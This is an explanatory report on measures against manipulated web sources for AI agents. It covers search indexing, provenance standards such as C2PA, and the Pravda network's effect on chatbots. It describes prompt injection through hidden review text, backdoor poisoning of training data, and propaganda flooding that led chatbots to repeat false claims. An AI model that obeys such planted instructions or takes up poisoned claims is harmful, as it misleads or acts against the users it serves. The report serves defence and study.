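# Web-wide measures against manipulated sources for AI agents: provenance standards, source attestation and search index rules

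## How web pages reach an AI agent and where the wider web could intervene

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that searches, reads and acts over several steps for a user. Much of what it reads comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. Some of this material comes from manipulated sources, which are web pages or media files that someone made or altered to mislead people or AI systems. Developers usually respond by strengthening the agent itself, either by training the model to resist deceptive text or by filtering what it reads.

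Other measures act on the web before an agent reads a page. Standards bodies write formats for signed records of where a file came from, rating organisations publish lists of outlets they vouch for, and search companies set rules on which pages they store and show. These measures could protect many agents at once, including those whose developers did little about manipulated sources. But publishers, search companies and AI developers have to adopt them, often without an obvious reward.

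### From a question to an answer

On 15 May 2026 Google announced a guide for website owners on how its AI answers draw on the web. The guide's worked example is how to fix a lawn full of weeds. Suppose a user asks an agent that question and tells it to order whatever product it recommends.

Long before a user asks a question, a program called a crawler collects web pages that may be used to answer it. Because the web has no central registry, Google's crawler finds new pages by following links from pages it already knows and by reading lists that site owners submit, according to Google's documentation of how Search works. It loads each page much as a browser would and runs the page's scripts. Site owners can turn crawlers away with robots.txt, a file of instructions on the site.

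In the next step, indexing, Google's systems analyse a page's text, images and video, group pages with similar content, and pick one page from each group as the version to show. Posting an identical article at a hundred addresses may therefore gain a publisher little more than posting it once, though a hundred reworded versions would be harder to group. Google doesn't guarantee that it will index any page, and low quality is one reason it may leave a page out.

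The model splits the question into several searches, a step Google calls query fan-out. For the lawn question, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The search engine ranks the stored pages that match each search and returns the top results, which the model uses to write its answer. Fetching pages when a question is asked and giving them to the model is called retrieval. Google's AI features can use a page only if it is in the index and eligible to appear in search results with a text extract. Fan-out also gives a manipulator more targets, since a page too obscure to rank for the broad question may rank well for one of the narrower searches.

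People who search for themselves can scan the results, skip a dubious one and try again. When a model does the reading, according to Microsoft's May 2026 post *Evolving role of the index*, the user sees a finished answer and would have to open the cited sources to check it. The system searches repeatedly, basing each new search on what it has already read, so an error from an early page can carry into later steps unnoticed. Cutting pages into short passages can also distort their meaning before the model receives them. Microsoft concludes that an index for AI answers has to record where sources contradict each other, and that a system should sometimes decline to answer. The company sells this kind of retrieval, and its post reports no error rates.

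Some agents operate a browser and take in more than text. They may work from screenshots, from the page's underlying code structure, or, as Google notes, from the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers prepare for screen readers. In the lawn example, the agent compares products, chooses one and orders it, so a false claim can lead to a purchase as well as a wrong statement.

Few companies run an index of the whole web, and many agents share one. Microsoft states in *Elevating the Role of Grounding on the AI Web* (February 2026) that its retrieval service powers "nearly every major AI assistant in the market". It names no customers, but if the statement is even roughly right, Microsoft's decision about a page affects the users of many competing assistants.

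Agents can also bypass the index. OpenAI runs OAI-SearchBot to gather pages for ChatGPT's search results, GPTBot to gather pages that may go into training, and ChatGPT-User to open a page when a user's request calls for it. OpenAI warns site owners that robots.txt rules may not apply to visits by ChatGPT-User. An agent that follows a link from an email, for instance, may open a page that no search engine would have shown it.

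### The slower route through training data

Web pages also reach an agent through its model's training data. Developers assemble crawled pages into very large collections, filter them, and train the model to predict the remaining text. A new page can affect retrieval as soon as a search engine indexes it, but it affects what the model has learned only after the next round of training. That effect can last as long as the model is in use. If a site allows both OpenAI's search crawler and its training crawler, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes.

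Waight, Yang and colleagues traced Chinese state media text into AI training data in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026). They searched CulturaX, a public training collection, for five-word sequences that also appeared in text the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, which was 1.64% of the Chinese documents in the collection and roughly 41 times the figure for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. The researchers then trained Llama-2-13b, an open model, further on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons when the question was in Chinese. In a commercial model's training data, these documents are scattered among a vast amount of other text,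 so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), study co-author Brandon Stewart says that language models "separate the message from the messenger". A trained model does not keep a reliable record of which page a piece of information came from, so a warning label on the original page helps only if developers act on it when they choose the training data.

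How much text a manipulator needs depends on the aim and the language. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found in 2025 that 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a trigger. The number stayed nearly constant for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These backdoors were simple and had low-stakes effects, and teaching a model to react to a trigger is different from teaching it a false claim. For false claims, the competing text matters more. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted state media in the web crawls that developers use for training. It made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. In languages with little other material online, a few outlets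 can supply much of the text a model learns from.

### Four kinds of manipulation

Some publishers post false claims in bulk, so that searches and crawlers find the same story on many apparently separate sites. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed Portal Kombat, a coordinated group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites better known as the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an open language model, cites the network as a reason for filtering Russian-language pages out of the model's training data.

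Self-written promotional pages are more ordinary. A herbicide maker might publish what looks like an independent comparison of lawn products, rank its own first, and pay bloggers to mention it. Every sentence on the page may be defensible, because the deception is about who wrote it and why. Google warns site owners in its guide that seeking "inauthentic mentions" helps less than they might expect, since its ranking systems favour good content and other systems block spam. Google gives no figures for how often those systems succeed.

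A hidden instruction, or prompt injection, is text that someone places in a page so that an AI system takes it for a command. For example, a product review could include white text on a white background telling any agent to order a particular brand, while a human shopper sees an ordinary review. According to the lay summary of *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, anyone who can write a public review, post a comment or send a calendar invitation can plant such text. A well-run shop's site may therefore carry it without its owner knowing.

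A seller could mislead an agent with an altered image or video, such as a photograph edited so that a bare lawn seems to have turned green within a week. Search services now deliver images and video directly to agents. Web IQ, for example, supplies them from Bing's index alongside web pages and news, according to Neowin's *Microsoft introduces Web IQ, a Bing-powered search system built for AI agents*. A genuine photograph with a false caption can be just as misleading, and no test for alteration will catch it.

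### Signatures, watermarks and the limits of knowing the origin

A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same number, and changing a single letter or pixel gives a different one. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 256 bits whatever the size of the file. A reader who has the original hash from a safe source can compare it with a new hash of the file to see whether the file has changed. An attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash can defeat this check.

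Digital signatures let a reader's software check that a publisher signed an article and that no one has changed it since. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and gives out the public one. To sign an article, the publisher's software computes its hash and combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature. The reader's software computes the hash again from the article it received, then uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. If someone has changed the article, or signed it with another key, the check fails.

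The reader still has to know whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement by a third party that a public key belongs to a named organisation or web domain. Programs that check signatures carry a trust list of the certificate issuers or signers they accept, so whoever maintains that list decides which signatures those programs trust.

Signatures and certificates are usually stored as metadata attached to a file, so a platform that strips metadata from uploaded pictures removes them. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to pixels or a slight statistical bias in a model's choice of words, so a detector can still find it after the metadata is gone. A watermark holds much less information than a signed record, and heavy editing or rewording can destroy it.

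None of these techniques tests whether a statement is true. A valid signature from X shows that someone holding X's key signed exactly this content, so a propaganda site can validly sign every article it publishes. Li and colleagues had models answer questions about territorial disputes after retrieving articles from a particular country's state media, and the answers shifted toward that country's claims. The shift was strongest with English-language articles, which governments aim at foreign readers. The articles all came from identified outlets, so even perfect provenance records, which show where each piece came from and how it was changed, would have revealed nothing wrong. Knowing an article's origin helps when the reader, human or machine, uses it to decide how far to believe the article's claims.

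### The case for acting on the web as a whole

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, SSRN preprint, March 2026) argues that hardening individual agents is "likely insufficient in isolation", though it calls technical defences the primary line of protection. Developers can train models on hostile examples, screen sources before the agent reads them, scan pages for hidden instructions, and monitor the agent's output for sudden changes in behaviour.

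Their doubts come from three difficulties. First, traps, their word for content built to misdirect or exploit agents, can look like ordinary persuasive writing, and the harm may appear long after the agent read the page. Second, it is hard to trace a bad output back to the page that caused it. Third, attackers adapt to each new defence. A search company or rating body has to recognise the same subtle pages and deal with the same adaptive attackers. But with a web-wide measure, a bad page that one organisation finds can then be kept from many agents.

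Franklin and colleagues propose three interventions at this level: web standards that let sites declare content meant for AI, reputation scores for domains based on whether they have hosted malicious content, and citations that users can check. They outline all three in a single paragraph and don't test any of them.

Content declarations, reputation scores and citations each leave a gap. A dishonest site can make the same declaration as an honest one, and a declaration has no effect if search companies ignore it. Google, for example, tells site owners that Search does not use llms.txt, a file some sites publish to guide language models. A new domain has no history on which to base a reputation score, and an instruction hidden in a customer review would benefit from the shop's good reputation. Citations are the easiest of the three to introduce, since AI developers can add them without help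 from publishers, but they protect only users who open them.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed design, with a new page format for agents, a four-level scale for how closely humans supervised the content, and a chain of signed records showing what each piece derives from. The design is aimed more at AI-generated text that feeds further AI-generated text than at deliberate deception, so a propaganda office with a full staff of human editors could truthfully claim a high level of supervision.

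### Three levers

Web-wide measures work by labelling the content, vouching for the source or changing the index.

Labelling attaches a record to a page or file that states where it came from and how it was changed. C2PA is the main technical standard for such records in images and video. Labels suit altered media, where the history of the file is in question, but they do little about a false article that its author signs openly. Labelling works only if the publisher adds the label, the platforms in between preserve it, and the agent checks it. As long as most honest pages carry no label, an agent can infer very little from a missing one.

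A third party can vouch for a source through source attestation, a checkable statement about who the publisher is or how it works. This is more directly relevant to bulk publication and disguised promotion, because both depend on readers mistaking the publisher for something else. However, someone has to carry out and pay for the assessments. New and small publishers may go unassessed for a long time, and an assessor can be wrong or partisan.

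A search company can remove a page from its index, rank it lower or decline to collect it. It does not need the publisher's cooperation, and agents that search through the index benefit without any change to their own software. But a site removed by mistake also disappears from the search results of every agent that depends on the index. Index changes do not affect pages that an agent opens from a direct link or anything a model has already learned in training.

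## The Pravda network and AI chatbots

The Pravda network is the best-documented case of bulk publishing that may target AI systems. Researchers broadly agree on how the network works, but not on how much it changes chatbots' answers or why chatbots sometimes cite it. Most of their tests used chatbots with web search, which retrieve pages much as agents do but usually only write an answer.

### How the network publishes

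VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 sites made for particular places. Their operators publish only posts copied automatically from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and the websites of local institutions. The oldest sites date from 2013 and carried mostly harmless local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the operators added 41 sites for Ukrainian towns, and in June 2023 they launched five for western countries. They use machine translation carelessly. One French article, for example, called Catherine Colonna, a former foreign minister, "The Column".

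In a second report, VIGINUM (2024) traced the sites' creation and operation to TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea founded by Yevgeny Shevchenko. The agency said TigerWeb may work for an unknown client. The European Union sanctioned the company and Shevchenko in 2025, but the sites kept publishing. By March 2026 the network was translating material into more than eighty languages on more than 150 sites, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). The lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, lists TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT as the network's five most-used sources. The EU bans several of these outlets from broadcasting, and the network republishes their articles at new web addresses.

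The five western sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months of 2023, about 1,700 a day. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) put the whole network's 2024 output at 3.6 million articles. Few people seem to read them. In November 2023 the western sites averaged about 31,000 visits each, and by late December the French site's Telegram channel had 119 subscribers.

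### Are machines the intended readers?

The network publishes a great deal for a small audience, which is one reason to suspect that it writes for machines. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) concludes that the network appears to be set up to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content. The project uses the term "LLM grooming" for publishing text in bulk so that large language models learn it in training or find it through retrieval.

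The evidence of intent is indirect. Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, point to a talk in which John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But according to NewsGuard, Dougan runs a separate network of about 300 websites, so his remark is weak evidence of TigerWeb's intent.

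Leaked documents from another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, describe plans to influence both search results and chatbots with Wikipedia-style reference sites and about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. Bloomberg obtained 73 of the documents, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026). Some Russian operators therefore do want to reach AI systems. For the Pravda network itself, ordinary search traffic remains a plausible motive. VIGINUM explained the network's search optimisation as a way to reach a wide audience, and the operators were running similar sites years before chatbots became popular.

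### NewsGuard's audit of March 2025

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers. In one story, fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion burned an effigy of Donald Trump. The story came from a video staged by Storm-1516, a Russian influence campaign, and four chatbots repeated it as fact and cited Pravda sites, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT—it’s run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025).

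NewsGuard chose stories it already knew to be false, and many were oddly specific. In one, an official in Ukraine's defence ministry had stolen $46 million; in another, President Zelensky had spent €14.2 million of military aid on a retreat once frequented by Hitler. Asking about these examples tests how chatbots handle planted stories, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would come across one.

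*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) adds that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its rules for scoring answers, and that it mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. Because the network copies everything it publishes, each of the 15 stories was also available elsewhere. The 33% figure therefore doesn't show how many false answers the network caused.

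### A rival explanation: missing coverage

Alyukov and colleagues ran their own audit on 22 April 2025 and published it that October in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. They adapted five of the questions from NewsGuard's audit. Three more asked about broad claims that major media had widely debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The remaining five repeated narrow details from Pravda stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

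Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four of the 34 used the link to support the claim. The other 30 rejected or questioned the claim, but ten of them said reports conflicted, and only one identified the Pravda site as a known source of disinformation.

None of the 34 links appeared in answers to the broad questions. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network mainly because of data voids, topics on which a search finds little or no reliable material. When a user asks about laboratories in Armenia and no trustworthy outlet has covered the claim, the search returns the pages that mention it, and the chatbot bases its answer on them. On a well-covered topic, better sources push the same sites out of the results. VIGINUM had seen this pattern on Google in 2023, when the French site was not among the first results for "France Ukraine"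 but came top for an obscure query about a Palestinian trade union leader.

The sample is small for such a general conclusion. All 34 links came from five questions, and Copilot produced 28 of them. The researchers also told each chatbot to list its sources with links. Few ordinary users do this, and it may have raised the count.

In the same study, Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, the highest rate of the four chatbots, but never linked to a Pravda site. That rate works out to 14 of the 21 false answers. The claims may have come from other pages or from training data, or Gemini may have generated them without a source. Counting links to Pravda sites would not detect any of these cases.

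### What reached the training crawls

DFRLab looked for the network in training data instead. For *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, it searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. The archive held 37 pages from the network's main English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to how the site sets up its robots.txt file and its sitemap, a directory of pages that crawlers can follow.

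Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so the 40,000 Pravda pages would make up 0.002% of a release even if they were all in the same one. They matter more for narrow topics, where they may be a large part of what the archive holds, and for languages with little text online. DFRLab also cites Anthropic's backdoor experiment, but that experiment did not test false claims.

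Developers may filter out a page in Common Crawl before training a model. DFRLab tested what Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta, had learned by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it could produce the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the lab could not meaningfully test Pravda pages and used other propaganda for comparison.

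The model reproduced almost word for word an RT article from January 2023 about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Doppelgänger influence operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Many pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that circulate state media stories, were empty in the archive because their text loads through scripts that Common Crawl's crawler does not run.

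DFRLab's tests suggest that propaganda can pass through the archive into a model, depending on page design, the number of copies and the developer's filters, which is a narrower finding than its statement that training data "has already been compromised". A model that recites an article when given its first sentence won't necessarily assert the article's claims to a user. Waight and colleagues showed that extra training on state-scripted text shifts a model's answers, but nobody has yet shown that Pravda pages have had this effect on a commercial model.

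### Tests of newer models

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), the largest audit so far, appeared in December 2026. It used a program to write 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models, and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions aligned with the propaganda, and the rate was lower for questions based on ordinary news. Models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news far more often. The best model depended on the measure. Gemini cited no Kremlin-linked sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's version of events, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with that version.

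Other tests in 2026 found higher rates with narrower sets of questions. In July, six chatbots answered 30 questions about 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above those results failed more often. The think tank Demos asked five models about claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation, and about one answer in six supported the claims, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026).

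The highest repetition rates come from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which tested claims chosen for having little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the claims in about 70% of answers, including answers that named the source and warned the reader. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral did so in 34%. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral gave answers ranging from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

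These tests used different models and scoring as well as different questions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap between under 10% and about 70% fits the idea that missing coverage matters a great deal. Capable models remain vulnerable when nearly every page they find makes the same false claim.

### Flooding or missing coverage

LLM grooming and data voids can both help explain the same answer, since the first is about why someone publishes the pages and the second is about when a chatbot uses them. An invented event has no reliable coverage at first because there was nothing to report. In February 2026, for example, twenty Pravda sites carried a story about a phone call in which Zelensky supposedly told Belgium's prime minister that the front was collapsing. The story came from the website of a Belgian radio station that mostly covers entertainment, and DFRLab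 found no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet that reported the call. A chatbot that searched for it then would have found little except the network's copies. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, also blames missing coverage.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind. But copying everything is an easy way to cover obscure topics, since the operator doesn't have to guess which ones users will ask about. Alyukov and colleagues also argue that successful grooming would produce Pravda links in answers to all kinds of questions. Links are not a good test of whether the material influenced a model through training, because a model can repeat a claim it has learned without linking to the page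 it came from.

An experimenter could test whether retrieval errors come mainly from missing reliable coverage or from the volume of Pravda pages by changing one at a time. If missing coverage is the main cause, adding one accurate article that ranks well should correct the answer, even with every Pravda page still online. If volume is the main cause, answers should get worse as copies multiply, even with the same number of reliable articles. NPR describes a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues that points to a combination of the two. It found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

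Testing whether Pravda pages influenced a model through its training requires switching off web search. A developer could compare a model trained before a false story appeared with a later version trained after it, or train two copies of a model, one with Pravda pages and one without. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a benchmark by the Estonian group Propastop that tests models without web search. The benchmark measures resistance to Russian propaganda in general, though, and can't trace a wrong answer to particular pages.

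On present evidence, a lack of coverage by other sources is the better explanation of when chatbots cite the Pravda network. It is still unknown how the volume of material the network publishes affects trained models.

### Where the three levers could have acted

Labelling the network's pages when they were published would have done little. The sites publish under their own names, so a signature would not have exposed them, and VIGINUM found that the French site already listed its sources under every article. Chatbots may also disregard information about a source. Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from Russian outlets under EU sanctions, and three supplied full summaries with links. Some did so after opening pages that mentioned the sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

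Source attestation could have helped during retrieval, when a chatbot selects which results to rely on. VIGINUM published its list of sites a year before NewsGuard's audit, so the list could have been used to flag many of them to chatbots. Such a list needs constant upkeep. For example, the main English site that DFRLab later found in Common Crawl has a different domain name from the one VIGINUM listed. According to The Decoder, Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and used the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network, instead. Alyukov and colleagues still got Pravda links from Copilot that April, so the change was either incomplete or temporary. When a topic has no reliable coverage, a warning about the only available source helps if the chatbot then reports that it found nothing trustworthy.

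Search companies and crawl operators could have acted earliest, by leaving the sites out of their collections. Nine months after VIGINUM's report, Common Crawl held only 37 pages from the main English site, so excluding the site then would have kept out nearly all of the 40,000 pages it held later. Excluding the sites would not have removed copies elsewhere. In December 2023, for instance, an editor cited two Pravda articles on a French Wikipedia page about the Red Sea.

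GDI tried a similar measure by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one answer with it. Ten answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to show any effect.

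## Content Credentials for images and video

Signed labels are more useful against altered photographs and videos than against the Pravda network's openly published articles. The main standard for recording a file's history comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a Linux Foundation project whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Records that follow the standard are known publicly as Content Credentials.

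### What a manifest contains

A C2PA record, or manifest, consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. An assertion is one statement about the file, such as which camera model took the picture or that someone cropped it. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds and lets companies add their own. Every manifest must include an assertion that records the actions performed on the file and another, called a hard binding, that ties the manifest to the file with a hash.

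The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each one. The camera or program that builds the manifest then signs the claim with a private key. If someone changes an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they also change the claim to match, the signature check fails.

A JPEG file usually includes its manifest, which can't contain a hash of itself. The hard binding therefore skips parts of the file, called exclusion ranges. Software can also exclude details such as location, so a photographer can remove them later without breaking the signature.

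When someone edits a signed picture, the editing program writes a new manifest and keeps the old one, listed as an ingredient. An ingredient can be an earlier version of the same picture, a clip used in a longer video, or an input such as the prompt for an image generator. A finished file can therefore carry a chain of manifests going back to the camera.

Most manifests also need a time-stamp, because signing certificates expire. The signing program sends a hash to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that returns a signed statement of the time. A checker can then confirm that the signature dates from when the certificate was still valid. A camera without an internet connection can't get a time-stamp when it signs, but other software can add one later, as long as the certificate hasn't expired.

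### One photograph from camera to agent

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded high street. Her camera builds a manifest containing details of the camera, a thumbnail of the image and hashes that bind the manifest to the image, as in the example in C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*. The camera signs the claim in the manifest and embeds the manifest in the JPEG.

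At the newspaper, a picture editor crops and brightens the photograph. The editing program checks the camera's manifest, records the result of the check and lists that manifest as an ingredient. It then writes a second manifest that describes the edits and contains a hash of the new file, and signs this manifest with its own key. The newspaper's publishing system makes a smaller copy for the website and adds a third manifest. C2PA calls this last one the active manifest.

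Later, a user asks an agent whether the flood reached the high street. The agent downloads the picture and runs a validator, a program that checks manifests. The validator:

1. checks the signature on the active manifest with the public key in the signer's certificate;
2. traces that certificate to an issuer on its trust list;
3. checks the time-stamp and, if its developer included this step, whether the issuer has revoked the certificate;
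4. computes the hashes of the assertions and the picture again and compares them with the signed ones.

If everything matches, the agent knows that the publishing system signed exactly this file, and it can read the recorded history.

If someone changes one pixel but leaves the manifest in place, the signature on the claim is still valid because the claim hasn't changed. But the file's hash no longer matches the signed one, so the hash check fails. The validator can report that the file has changed since signing but not by how much, so compressing a picture causes the same failure as painting out a rescue boat.

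The agent can verify the camera's signature on the first manifest, but it can't compute the original file's hash because it doesn't have that file. It has to rely on the editing program to have checked the original properly and listed the edits accurately. It can also visually compare the edited version with the camera's thumbnail.

Apple (2026) argues that under C2PA, a failure anywhere in the editing chain can go unnoticed. Apple's rival system, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro, signs the pixel data at the sensor. Apple's servers then develop the picture and sign the result, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Developers quickly objected that someone could still photograph a screen. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomes the feature after campaigning for one like it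 for more than a decade, but sees unanswered questions. The feature gives agent developers a second kind of signature to support.

### Who counts as a trusted signer

The C2PA trust list names the organisations that may issue signing certificates, and a second list covers time-stamping authorities. The signing certificates go to the hardware and software that make manifests, so confirming which newspaper vouches for a picture requires a separate check of the publisher's identity.

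C2PA replaced an older, interim trust list and froze it on 1 January 2026. Validators may still consult it for older material, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, a guide from a group that promotes the standard. At that point Verify, the C2PA's public checking tool, had not yet moved from the interim list to the official one. Two agents could therefore disagree about the same photograph because their validators use different lists.

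A product must complete C2PA's conformance program to get a certificate under the official list. The program also covers validators and certificate issuers. Applicants sign a legal agreement and submit documents, including a description of how the product creates and protects its keys. C2PA adds accepted products to a public list. Each signing certificate contains an assurance level, 1 or 2, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. Level 2 indicates more confidence that the product was working as intended when it signed. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach level 2, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

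An agent could consider the level when deciding how much to trust a manifest. The owner of an ordinary computer can alter the program that writes the assertions, while phones and cloud services protect better against this.

### How files lose their manifests

Few websites serve the exact file that a camera or editing program produced. A content management system makes copies in several sizes, a delivery network (servers that store a site's files close to its readers) may convert them to a more compact format, and social platforms often compress them again. Unless the software at each step writes a new manifest, the new file has either no manifest or one whose hash no longer matches. C2PA acknowledges that platforms routinely remove or corrupt manifests in this way. A screenshot also loses the manifest.

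Keeping provenance data costs platforms money. The blogger Sean Goedecke notes that a manifest adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to a file, and he doubts that social media companies will change their systems without regulation. At 100 kilobytes per manifest, a billion pictures would need another 100 terabytes of storage, and platforms would also have to pay to send the data to viewers. Camera makers can sell provenance as a feature, but platforms pay for records that mostly benefit other people. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to retain such data where technically feasible.

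Some publishing software now handles manifests. Fotoware, a Norwegian company whose system stores and organises pictures for museums and other institutions, added support in September 2026, according to blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026). A newspaper would need every later step, including its delivery network, to handle manifests too.

Social platforms differ widely in how they show provenance information. For *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), the Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues signed an AI-generated picture on 17 February and recorded how five platforms presented it. LinkedIn automatically displayed the Content Credentials icon, which viewers could select to see the provenance information. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the labels in the examples appeared after the uploader chose to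 add them.

A platform could read a file's manifest, show a label and then discard the manifest, so the label doesn't establish that the manifest is still in the file. Goedecke reports that an image sent as a Facebook message comes back without its manifest. TikTok took a seat on C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). This suggests commitment to the standard but isn't evidence that downloaded TikTok videos keep their manifests.

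### Recovering a lost manifest

A publisher can prepare for the loss of a picture's attached manifest by storing a copy in an online repository and putting a matching identifier in the picture as a watermark. If the attached manifest is missing, a validator reads the watermark and uses the identifier to find the stored copy. C2PA defines a common way to query repositories but doesn't run a central one, and in September 2025 its members were still discussing how a validator should find the right repository.

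If a picture has no watermark, the validator can try a fingerprint, which is a hash computed from the picture's general appearance. A resized copy has the same or a similar fingerprint, but unrelated pictures occasionally have the same one. C2PA therefore recommends that a person review any manifest recovered this way, which an unattended agent can't arrange.

Recovering a manifest only partly solves the problem. If a social platform compresses the flood photograph, an agent can use the watermark to find the newspaper's manifest, but the compressed copy won't match the hash there, which was computed from the newspaper's file. The agent has good reason to think the picture derives from the newspaper's photograph, but it can't rule out that someone removed the boat.

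Young and colleagues worked through this kind of case systematically. They listed 60 combinations of results that a validator might get from a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint, allowing for attacks and errors. They gave 20 of them a high-confidence rating, and all 20 include an exact match between the file and the hash in a signed manifest:

| What the validator finds | Combinations | Confidence |
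|---|---:|---|
| The attached manifest is valid and its hash matches the file | 16 | High |
| The attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but a watermark leads to a stored manifest that does | 4 | High |
| No exact match through the manifest or the watermark | 40 | Low, lowest or none |

A watermark alone isn't enough for the high rating. It is designed to survive changes to the picture, so it can't show that the picture is unchanged. A fingerprint has the same weakness and can also produce false matches. Young and colleagues recommend that public validators show only high-confidence results and reserve weaker matches for forensic investigators.

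The 20 combinations are a third of those theoretically possible, but they don't represent a third of files on the web. According to the study, most files will have no provenance data until more companies adopt the standard. Re-encoding changes the hash, so the watermark route gives high confidence only when someone removed the manifest without changing the picture data, which most social platforms don't do.

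The ratings also assume that software created and signed the file in a well-protected cloud service, as an AI image generator might. The flood photograph came from a camera, and Young and colleagues think conventional offline cameras can't provide high-confidence results unless their hardware includes a secure area for signing. With an ordinary camera, a matching hash still shows that the file hasn't changed since signing, but it gives less assurance that the original assertions were accurate.

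### The 2026 security analysis

Microsoft's ratings depend on validators that check signatures and certificates correctly. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026) reported that conforming validators often fail to do so. The team, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the forensics firm Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency, examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and the conformance program.

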